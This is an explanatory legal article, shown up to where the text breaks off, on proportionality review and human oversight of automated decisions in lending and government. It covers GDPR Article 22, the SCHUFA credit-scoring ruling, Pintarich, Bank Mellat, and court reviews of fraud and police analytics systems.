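# Proportionality Review and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Finance and Government

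## What proportionality review and human oversight are

Proportionality review and human oversight are the two main legal checks on automated decisions, which are outcomes about a person that a computer system produces by evaluating their data. In proportionality review, a court decides whether a measure that limits a right achieves enough to justify the burden on the people affected. Human oversight means that people supervise an automated system, whether by reviewing individual cases or by monitoring the system as a whole. Proportionality review developed in constitutional law and applies primarily to governments. The rules on human oversight come mostly from statutes on personal data and apply to both banks and ministries. A system that passes one check may still fail the other. For example, a clerk may carefully read every file in a system that collects far more data than it needs. A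 well-justified system may also make a serious error about one person that goes unnoticed because nobody is supervising it.

### A loan refused in seconds

In an ordinary online loan application, a woman asks a bank for €5,000 and enters her income, rent and address on its website. The bank's software retrieves her credit score, a number that predicts how likely a person is to repay a debt. Within seconds, the software refuses the loan without any employee having seen the application.

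That refusal came from data, a model and a cut-off. The data are her own answers and records of how she handled earlier debts, which a credit agency usually holds. The model is a formula that analysts have fitted to data on past borrowers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the German agency SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The result is a probability of default, often converted into points.

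The bank sets the cut-off by comparing its expected gain with its expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that the borrower defaults, *G* the bank's gain if she repays and *L* its loss if she does not. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is larger than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the bank earns €300 on a good loan of this size and loses €2,700 on a bad one, the break-even point is 300 / 3,000, or 10%. Our applicant's predicted risk is 12%, so the software turns her down.

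If the prediction is accurate, 88 of every 100 people with her score would have repaid. Refusing all of them makes commercial sense, but most of the refusals are false positives, meaning that the system has wrongly flagged people who would have repaid. Moving the cut-off changes the number of false positives but does not eliminate them, and the applicant cannot tell whether she is one. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, uses much the same example and points out that the customer cannot see why the bank refused her or whether its system rejects a disproportionate share of, for example, women.

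### The four questions of proportionality review

Suppose for a moment that the lender is a state development bank and that a court treats it as part of the government. The applicant complains that the scoring system intrudes on her private life. The court would put four questions:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Does the measure pursue a purpose that the law accepts? Protecting public money from bad loans would qualify.
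2. **Suitability.** Does the measure help to achieve the aim? If the score predicts default no better than chance, the system fails here.
3. **Necessity.** Would a less intrusive measure serve the aim as well? Perhaps the bank could drop her address from the model and predict just as accurately.
4. **Balancing.** Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected? A tiny gain in accuracy may not justify trawling through years of a person's spending.

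A measure that fails any one of these is unlawful. In practice, much of the argument is over the words "as well" in the third. A bank can nearly always name a gentler method, such as having staff read every application, but it can nearly always object that this method is slower or more expensive. Many cases depend on how much loss of efficiency a court will tolerate before it stops calling the alternative equally good.

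The test in this form comes from German law. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the rule of law and the nature of basic rights, although the Basic Law of 1949 does not set it out. In the pharmacy judgment of 1958, an early landmark, the court struck down Bavaria's restrictions on opening new pharmacies because milder rules could protect public health.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Its second paragraph allows a public authority to interfere only "in accordance with the law" and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including the economic well-being of the country and the prevention of crime. The article does not mention proportionality, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg reads that requirement into "necessary". In discrimination cases, Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, the court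 similarly looks for "a reasonable relationship of proportionality" between means and aim. It often weighs everything together instead of taking the questions in strict order.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit. It names the principle of proportionality and requires that a limitation on a right be necessary, genuinely meet an objective of general interest, and respect the "essence" of the right. No benefit can therefore justify a measure that destroys the core of a right.

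Canada's proportionality test comes from the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *R v Oakes*. LawNow recounts that police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. Under the drug statute of the time, anyone in possession of a narcotic had to prove that he was not trafficking in it. The court held that this reversal of the burden of proof failed at suitability, which Canadian lawyers call "rational connection", because possession of a very small quantity is weak evidence of an intent to sell. Automated decisions can have the same defect when software draws a conclusion about a person from a fact that does not support it.

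Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes the Canadian test as having two stages. The government must first show that its goal is "pressing and substantial", and then that the means are proportionate to the goal. The second stage has three parts, so the test covers the same four questions. On one of them, *Oakes* required that a measure impair the right "as little as possible", but within months the Supreme Court was allowing legislators a reasonable margin, according to a Simon Fraser University summary of the cases.

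### What supervisors mean by proportionality

Financial supervisors use "proportionality" in a different sense, better called scaled regulation, in which duties grow with a firm's size or a system's risk. EU banking law, for example, requires a bank's internal controls to be proportionate to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the risks in its business. A small savings bank may therefore run its scoring model with less documentation and fewer committees than a multinational bank.

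The two meanings of "proportionate" protect different parties. Scaled regulation protects firms from rules that are too burdensome for their size, while proportionality review protects people from burdens that are excessive for the purpose they serve. A refusal from a small savings bank hurts the applicant as much as one from a multinational. When a bank calls its controls "proportionate" in a compliance report, it is usually telling its supervisor that they suit its size, without addressing whether they burden applicants more than their purpose justifies.

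### Why the state answers to the constitution and the lender to statute

Unlike the hypothetical development bank above, most lenders are private, and constitutional rights do not ordinarily bind them directly. Article 8(2) of the Convention refers to interference by a "public authority". The EU Charter applies to the Union's institutions, and to member states when they implement Union law. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the Canadian Charter applies only where government action is sufficient.

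Constitutional rights mainly bind the state because it can tax, search and imprison people, who cannot switch to a competitor. A private lender has no such powers, and it has rights of its own, including the freedom to choose whom it contracts with. Little of that freedom would remain if every refused customer could demand that the bank justify itself as a government must. Even so, the German constitutional court has required judges since its *Lüth* judgment of 1958 to interpret private law in the light of basic rights. But it is mostly legislatures that decide, by statute, how much of the constitutional protection private firms must provide.

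Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) write in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies constitutional commitments to everyday dealings. They contrast this with the United States, which in the 1970s applied comparable principles seriously to the federal government and, in the private sector, only to credit reporting. A refused loan is thus one of the few cases in which both legal systems applied to private companies early.

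The GDPR even makes companies answer something like the four questions. A firm that relies on its "legitimate interest" to process data has to define that interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the individual's rights do not override it. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) describes this test as "steeped in proportionality reasoning". Proportionality therefore applies to the lender, but as a statutory duty whose content and exceptions the legislature chose.

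### Three places for a human

People can enter an automated process at different points, which legal terms do not clearly distinguish. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these points by the person's causal role. In some processes, there is no outcome until a person acts. In others, the system produces outcomes by default, and a person can stop or change them. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference can be slight on paper. If software waits for an employee's approval, the employee is a gate. If it gives her thirty seconds to object and then goes ahead, she is a switch, and when she is busy, most outcomes will go through without her involvement.

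Applied to the loan, this gives three positions.

Before an outcome takes effect, a loan officer may read the application and the score and decide whether to lend. Legally, this counts as meaningful human involvement only if she has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. An officer who clicks "confirm" on four hundred refusals a day contributes no judgment, even though no refusal takes effect without her click.

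A risk manager may monitor the system by watching refusal rates and defaults. If he notices that the model has started turning down people who recently moved house, he can have it corrected. The correction can help thousands of future applicants, but it doesn't help those already refused unless somebody reopens their cases. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on this kind of oversight.

Finally, in human review on request, an employee reconsiders the refusal after the applicant challenges it. Like monitoring, this corrects an outcome the system has already produced, but the applicant has to request it. It therefore depends on her knowing that software made the decision and that she may object, and on her thinking an objection worth the trouble.

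Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor can protect people better than someone who gives each decision only a cursory check before approving it, and they use "human oversight" only for monitoring. They are right about cursory approval, but monitors and decision-makers protect different things. A monitor can find errors that show up only across many files, while a decision-maker reading one person's file can notice circumstances that don't appear in any pattern.

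### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22 of the GDPR

The rule that a machine should not decide alone is older than the web. France's data protection act of January 1978 opens, in the Sénat's printed text, with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. Its second article barred judges from basing a decision assessing human conduct even partly on automated profiling. Public authorities and private bodies could use such profiling, as long as it was not the sole basis for the decision. Later laws did not keep this distinction. The third article entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic used against them.

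Only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992, followed before the European Community adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995 (Bygrave, 2000, *Minding the machine*). The European Commission had included a version of the rule in its first proposal for the directive in 1990, arguing that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them and cannot do so when an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added a second reason, that a computer's output looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

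The 1992 draft covered only decisions that adversely affected a person. In its commentary, the Commission wrote that a bank could approve credit on an automatic score. After a negative score, however, the bank had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The final text, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, was broader because it dropped the word "adversely" and named creditworthiness among the personal aspects it covered. But it was also weaker, since it allowed automated decisions when making or performing a contract if the bank granted the customer's request or took "suitable measures", such as letting her put her point of view. It also let states choose the form of the right. Bygrave notes that Norway gave people a right that applied only if they exercised it, while Belgium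 prohibited such decisions.

Bygrave compares the article to a house of cards because it applied only when four conditions all held: there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it was based solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated the person's character in some respect. On this reading, the article would not cover a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty, but it would cover an automated refusal based on payment history.

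Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) replaced Article 15 and has applied since May 2018. Its first paragraph entitles people not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. That includes decisions made by profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as its first example of such a decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision.

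The second paragraph lifts the rule in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

When a firm relies on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires it to provide its own safeguards, which must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The fourth paragraph bars the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest permits it. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

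The contract exception is narrower on its face than it was in the Directive, since the decision must now be "necessary" and not merely taken in the course of contracting. The consent exception and the express right to human intervention are new. Under the main rule, a person must take a meaningful part in the decision before a refusal takes effect. If the bank can rely on contract or consent, the software may refuse on its own, and a person gets involved afterwards if the applicant asks. How much Article 22 protects our applicant therefore depends largely on how easily the bank can qualify for an exception.

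EU lawmakers are still debating that question. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a firm treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this gives up a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have been unpersuaded too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to remove the change. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists no amendment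 to Article 22 in that position. Talks with the European Parliament had to wait until Parliament agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions reach a deal, the 2016 wording still applies to the refused loan.

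## When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 protects the refused applicant only if the refusal is a decision, has legal or similarly significant effects for her and rests solely on automated processing. If any of these conditions fails, the article gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal, although the general rules on personal data still bind the bank. UK law keeps the same three conditions in the articles that replaced Article 22 there on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this change as a move from prohibition towards permission with safeguards. In either system, a bank or ministry that successfully argues that a condition is not met does not have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

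### Evaluating a person or applying a rule

Neither the GDPR nor its UK version defines "decision". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a definition in its March 2026 draft guidance (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). It defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The system has to evaluate or analyse personal information. If it only applies a rule that a human set beforehand, the ICO treats the human as the decision-maker.

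Its example of a preset rule is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. Software that rejects a card only carries out that choice. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" and then blocks the lease. Bygrave's cash machine, which refuses a withdrawal from an empty account, applies a preset rule, as the card software does. The loan refusal is a decision like the blocked lease because, although the bank's staff fixed the 10% cut-off in advance, it cannot be applied until the model has estimated the applicant's risk.

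The line is harder to apply to simpler systems. Suppose the bank scraps its model and refuses everyone who earns less than €1,500 a month. The software now only compares two numbers, which looks like applying a preset rule. If it is one, the applicant would lose the safeguards, although the refusal harms her as much as before and the new rule may predict default less well. It is also unclear how many rules a bank can combine before they amount to an evaluation. A scorecard that awards points for income, address and length of employment is itself a set of rules that staff wrote in advance. The draft also lists working out tax liabilities as an example of an outcome with legal effect, though much of that work consists of applying fixed rules.

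The final guidance may settle these points. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Governments often argue that their software sorts cases without deciding them. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to place visa applicants in three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials looked more closely at applicants in the higher levels. When two organisations challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications. The department dropped it in August 2020, before any hearing, so no court ruled on that defence. The defence looks weak under the ICO's draft definition, because the risk level determines how closely an official reads a file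 and so clearly influences what the official does, though whether extra scrutiny significantly affects an applicant is a separate question.

### Effects that are significant enough

A legal effect changes a person's rights or legal status, for example when an authority refuses a benefit or issues a fine. A refused loan usually changes neither, since nobody has a right to borrow from a particular bank. The applicant therefore relies on the second limb, "similarly significant" effects. The preamble gives refused online credit as an example.

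For less obvious cases, the ICO tells firms in its draft to consider how far an outcome affects someone's finances, work, health, education, housing, reputation or access to essential services. A freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud can qualify, while a video service's recommendations usually do not. The same output may be trivial for one customer and serious for another, so the ICO wants firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell which customers face serious effects.

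Even a temporary measure can count as an automated decision if it deprives someone of income. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported a penalty that followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and had closed some accounts permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while locked out. The Dutch authority treated these as fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

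Article 22 of the GDPR may cover favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones. Norway's immigration directorate uses software alone to grant some residence and citizenship applications and passes the others to caseworkers. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 covers the automatic approvals, because the EU's parallel directive on police data refers to "adverse" legal effects and the GDPR does not. If she is right, a bank that approves loans by software and sends every refusal to its staff still needs one of the article's exceptions for the approvals.

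### What "solely" has to mean

If "solely" were read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to nothing, since people design every model and often type in the data. Under the ICO's draft, neither activity counts as involvement in a decision. The test in the UK statute is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and EU regulators have read the GDPR in much the same way. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the group of EU data protection authorities took the view in 2017 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score.

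In the ICO's view, a decision is solely automated if no one considers the case before the organisation applies the outcome. If a bank checks only one in every twenty refusals, the other nineteen are solely automated.

These tests suit a single organisation that controls the whole process, but in consumer lending, one company often computes the score and another refuses the loan.

### The SCHUFA case

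A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which was 85.96% according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. It outlined its method but would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each one counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

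OQ complained in October 2018 to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reprints the judgment with an introduction.

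If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose protection under the GDPR. The regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA could withhold that information because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not supply it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court was also concerned that scoring would escape the rest of Article 22, so an agency would need no exception to justify it and would not have to offer human intervention.

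The Court then applied the three conditions to the score itself:

- **A decision.** The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which nobody disputed.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.

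The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the score played a "determining role" in lending. Its formal answer applies whenever a third party "draws strongly" on such a score to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

SCHUFA thus needed an exception of its own. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. The only possible exception was a section of German data protection law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was valid for this purpose because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if the section conflicted with EU law.

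According to Noguera, companies assumed before the ruling that a human at the final step kept a lending process outside Article 22. Noguera adds that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, a detail not in the judgment. Since the ruling, an employee in that role does not necessarily keep the agency outside the article.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no percentage and no test for "draws strongly". Two banks might buy the same score for the same woman. One automatically refuses everyone who scores below 90%, while the other examines her accounts, calls her employer and treats the score as one consideration among several. SCHUFA has made a decision about her in the first case and probably not in the second, although it supplied the same score to both banks.

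In the Verfassungsblog commentary, Nathan Genicot explains why this is hard to apply. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, and at that stage a credit agency may not know whether a bank, landlord, employer or insurer will buy the score, or how the buyer will use it. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the buyer uses the score.

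The judgment also leaves open whether a good score counts as a decision, because the evidence in the case concerned low scores. A bad score may end an application, while a good one may only let it proceed to further checks, so a lender can draw strongly on the first and weakly on the second.

Palmiotto considers *SCHUFA* an easy case, because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion. She expects courts to struggle to apply "determining role" in other fields, where officials combine a risk rating with interviews, documents and their own experience. National courts and regulators already examine staff training, reporting lines and chains of approval. These show how an organisation works, but an outsider who has just been refused cannot see them.

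### Whether the Court stretched the text

One can object that the Court rewrote Article 22. In ordinary speech, an agency that lends no money and has no contract with the consumer does not decide anything about her. SCHUFA had told OQ as much, and Genicot, who welcomes the ruling, concedes that this is strictly speaking true. Article 22 also describes a single decision that is both solely automated and significant in its effects, whereas the Court found the automation at SCHUFA and derived the effects from what the bank did next. Genicot remarks that the Court seems to have swapped two of the conditions, since it discussed under the heading of effects whether the score determines the outcome for the consumer. On this view, a decision need only rest "strongly", rather than "solely", on automated processing.

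But the Court interprets EU law by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and the wording allows a broader reading. An act can also affect someone through another person's predictable response. If a low score nearly always leads to refusal, the agency has in practice made the decision when it issues the score. A narrower reading would also invite evasion, because any lender could buy scores from another company and have an employee sign the refusals.

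This reply is convincing where a bank follows the score almost mechanically, as the Wiesbaden court had found. It is less convincing as the bank relies more on its own judgment, because the refusal then has two causes and the Court gave no method for weighing them.

### A tax letter with no decision behind it

OQ wanted a computed result to count as a decision so that she could challenge it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, a taxpayer wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision so that he could rely on it.

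Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After telephone calls with both men, a tax officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and eventually cancelled only part of the interest.

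All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two held that the office had not decided to cancel the interest, because a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion on the interest and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such situations would be rare.

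AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, traces this two-part test to an earlier judgment about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his ruling just before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, but the court had to determine when the ruling became final.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that a statement made for that purpose could not settle Pintarich's case. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter, receives a garbled version and signs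 it unread has still made a decision, and that using a template should make no difference. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an employee had been thinking.

The software evaluated nothing about Pintarich, so by the ICO's line it made no decision either. But if a decision needs a mental process, as the majority reasoned, then even a system that does evaluate people makes no decision when no human thought is involved, and the person affected may have nothing to rely on or to challenge. Full automation would then remove the outcome's status as a decision, which is what triggers protection under Article 22. The majority left room for exceptions by accepting that their test might not suit every issue. Parliament can also solve the problem by statute, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act does by treating a computer program's decisions as the agency's own.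 Where no such statute applies, Kerr's approach is fairer to the public, because people who receive a letter cannot inspect the thoughts of the official who sent it.

### One lending process under three wordings

A law may cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, or it may also cover technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making, as California's rules do. According to Rijo, California's duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. A law may also cover any decision that "involves" automated processing. The EU's AI Act comes close to this for systems that it classes as high-risk. Palmiotto explains that its requirements apply even if the system only supports the person who decides.

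If a bank's software proposes 100 refusals and staff confirm 98 but reverse two, their review may have been cursory or careful. An employee might have clicked through the list in half an hour and reversed two refusals because those applicants happened to telephone. Or an employee might have read every file, agreed that 98 applicants were too risky and found two whose records showed a repaid debt as unpaid. A reviewer who accepts the bank's 10% cut-off may have good reason to agree with the software most of the time.

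| Wording | Employee clicks through | Employee examines each file |
|---|---|---|
| "solely" | Covered | Not covered, though a score bought from an agency may be |
| "replaces or substantially replaces" | Covered | Not covered in California; arguable on the ordinary meaning |
| "involves" | Covered | Covered |

Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing depends on how the employee works, and a high confirmation rate is only a reason for suspicion. *SCHUFA* makes the second office harder to classify if the bank buys its scores from an agency. A low score there leads to refusal 98 times in 100, which seems to fit "almost all cases", so the agency may have made an automated decision despite the employee's care. But if the test is the lack of discretion that Palmiotto sees in the case, the agency has not made one, because the employee exercises discretion. The Court did not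 have to choose between frequency and discretion, because on her account of the facts both led to the same result. If the bank computes its own scores, no second company is involved and the information gap largely disappears, so it is uncertain whether a court would treat the score as a separate decision.

California's definition of "substantially replaces" sets a threshold close to "solely", because it covers only businesses that use the output without human involvement. The phrase sounds broader in ordinary language, where one could say that software has substantially replaced staff who accept 98% of its proposals, however carefully they read them. The definition largely rules out that argument.

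"Involves" covers both offices, so nobody has to investigate how the employee works. It would also cover a loan officer who works out a customer's monthly budget on a spreadsheet, so a legislature that chooses this wording has to limit it in another way, for instance to high-risk systems. The wording removes a bank's incentive to add a person who only clicks. Under "solely", such a person costs little and can keep the whole process outside the safeguards until a regulator or court looks at how the work is done.

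## How courts test government systems for proportionality

A person can challenge a government system as disproportionate if it intrudes on a right such as private life, whether or not it makes decisions, and whether or not humans are involved in them. The government must then justify the intrusion. Governments usually satisfy the tests of aim, suitability and necessity, so the hardest arguments tend to be about balancing.

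### An order against one bank

British courts take their version of the test from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about a government order with no software involved. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury told everyone in the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The statute required the order to be proportionate to the risk. Two lower courts upheld the order, but the Supreme Court set it aside by five votes to four.

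The aim of hindering a nuclear weapons programme was plainly important, but the order failed because it fitted that aim poorly. The trial judge had found that the risk came with international banking in general, and that Bank Mellat posed no more of it than comparable banks. The majority therefore thought that singling out one bank was arbitrary and out of proportion to anything the order could achieve. They also counted it against the Treasury that its justification in court differed from what ministers had told Parliament. The minority would have given the Treasury wide latitude and saw good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone.

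A fraud model can also treat similar cases differently. Suppose a benefits office investigates everyone in one district who changes bank accounts twice in a year, though such changes are just as common, and just as weakly linked to fraud, in other districts. The office would have to explain why it picked that district.

Lord Reed dissented on the result, but the whole court approved his statement of the test, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes. Under necessity, he asks whether a less intrusive measure would have served "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", so the alternative may be slightly less effective. Under balancing, he counts the importance of the objective only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". A ministry defending an automated fraud system can therefore count only the fraud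 that the system can be expected to prevent, not the whole national cost of fraud.

### Aim and suitability

Courts seldom rule against a government because of its system's aim. The Hague District Court (2020) reviewed SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government records for signs of welfare and tax fraud. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. The court accepted that fraud on this scale created a pressing need to act. The stated aim still matters later, because courts measure the system against it in the rest of the proportionality test.

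Suitability is not much harder to show. It requires only that the measure logically further the goal, as the UK Human Rights Blog explains. When the claimants in the Dutch case argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, the court replied that the European Convention did not require the state to show beforehand that the system was effective. Even a very inaccurate model will usually meet this standard.

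The Indian Supreme Court was more demanding in September 2018, when it reviewed Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. Rules against money laundering had required all account holders to link the number to their bank accounts, and banks had to block unlinked accounts until the holders complied. A majority upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme but struck down this requirement because the government had not explained how linking every account would reduce money laundering, or why banks' existing identity checks were inadequate. The majority also objected that the rule treated the whole population as suspects and could cut people off from their own money.

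The same majority upheld compulsory linking of Aadhaar to tax numbers. If one person holds three tax numbers, linking them to a unique identity number exposes the duplicates. But a launderer who banks under his real name passes an identity check, and linking his account to Aadhaar does not show where his money came from. Even under a lenient standard of suitability, a government has to be able to explain how its data would reveal the wrongdoing.

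### Necessity

Automated systems can find what officials would miss, which gives them an advantage over manual checks when courts ask whether a milder means would work as well. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), a case about police software in two German states, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in one sentence that no milder means could generate the same intelligence as effectively.

A challenger has a better chance of success by proposing narrower automation. On 27 December 2019 the French Constitutional Council ruled on a three-year pilot in which the tax and customs authorities could collect and analyse what people had published on online platforms. The Council upheld most of it. The authorities could use only content that was open to anyone without a password and that the person had deliberately made public. They could not use facial recognition or start proceedings without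 an official assessing the individual's situation.

The Council struck out one use of the system, against taxpayers who had still not filed a return 30 days after a formal demand. The authorities already knew that these people had not filed, so they did not need to search the internet to find out. The Council called this intrusion disproportionate without assessing necessity as a separate step, although its reasoning is about necessity. The decision also shows why a court should examine each purpose of a system separately, since a search that is useful for finding hidden businesses may be pointless against late filers.

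Judges are nevertheless wary of this question. Lord Reed repeated the American judge Harry Blackmun's warning that any judge with some imagination can think of a slightly milder measure, and added that this is especially easy for one who ignores cost and practicalities.

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. A welfare ministry pays benefits to a million people, 1,000 of whom are committing fraud, and can choose between two systems.

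| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found, out of 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| Innocent people flagged | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flagged people who committed fraud | 4.3% | 14.5% |

Most people that either system flags are innocent, as usually happens when wrongdoing is rare. The ministry chooses A, and a flagged claimant says it should have chosen B.

If the alternative has to serve the aim "as well", system A passes the necessity test, because system B is gentler but misses 50 more frauds. Under Lord Reed's wording, the claimant can argue that losing 50 cases out of 900 is acceptable. But a judge who takes Blackmun's warning seriously may well leave that choice to the ministry, in which case A passes again.

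### Balancing the two systems

Counting the harm changes the comparison. If the ministry chooses A over B, it finds 50 more frauds but flags 15,000 more innocent people, or 300 for each additional fraud. B flags about six for each fraud it finds.

Suppose that an average fraud costs €6,000. The 50 additional frauds are then worth €300,000, or €20 for each of the 15,000 additional innocent people flagged. If a flag means that a clerk glances at a file and closes it, a court might accept that trade-off. If the ministry suspends payments while it investigates, those 15,000 people may be unable to pay their rent. A would then fail the balancing test although it passed the necessity test.

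The ministry can plausibly reply that balancing means judging whether a measure's own benefit justifies its own harm, so A should be compared with having no system at all. On that comparison, the benefit is detecting 900 frauds, worth €5.4 million, or €270 for each of the 20,000 innocent people. The ministry may add that A also deters people from cheating.

Lord Reed's wording seems to allow this reply, since it refers to the contribution of "the measure". But if a court looks only at totals, the ministry can use the 850 frauds that B would also have found to justify the intrusion that only A causes. A court that knows about B has good reason to ask what the additional 15,000 flags achieved. It should also consider deterrence, but the ministry should have to show why wrongly flagging more people would deter more fraud.

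Even the narrower comparison requires someone to make the main judgment, which is how bad it is for an innocent person to be flagged. The German court has given the fullest explanation of how to do this.

### How data and method make an intrusion worse

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The program connects police databases that were previously separate. By the December 2022 hearing, 2,099 people had access, and police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them as a precaution against serious crime. Hamburg had passed a nearly identical law but had not yet used it.

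The complainants challenged the precautionary use, and the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case at the balancing stage of the proportionality test. Its basic rule is that a more severe intrusion needs a weightier justification. It then set out what makes automated analysis a severe intrusion.

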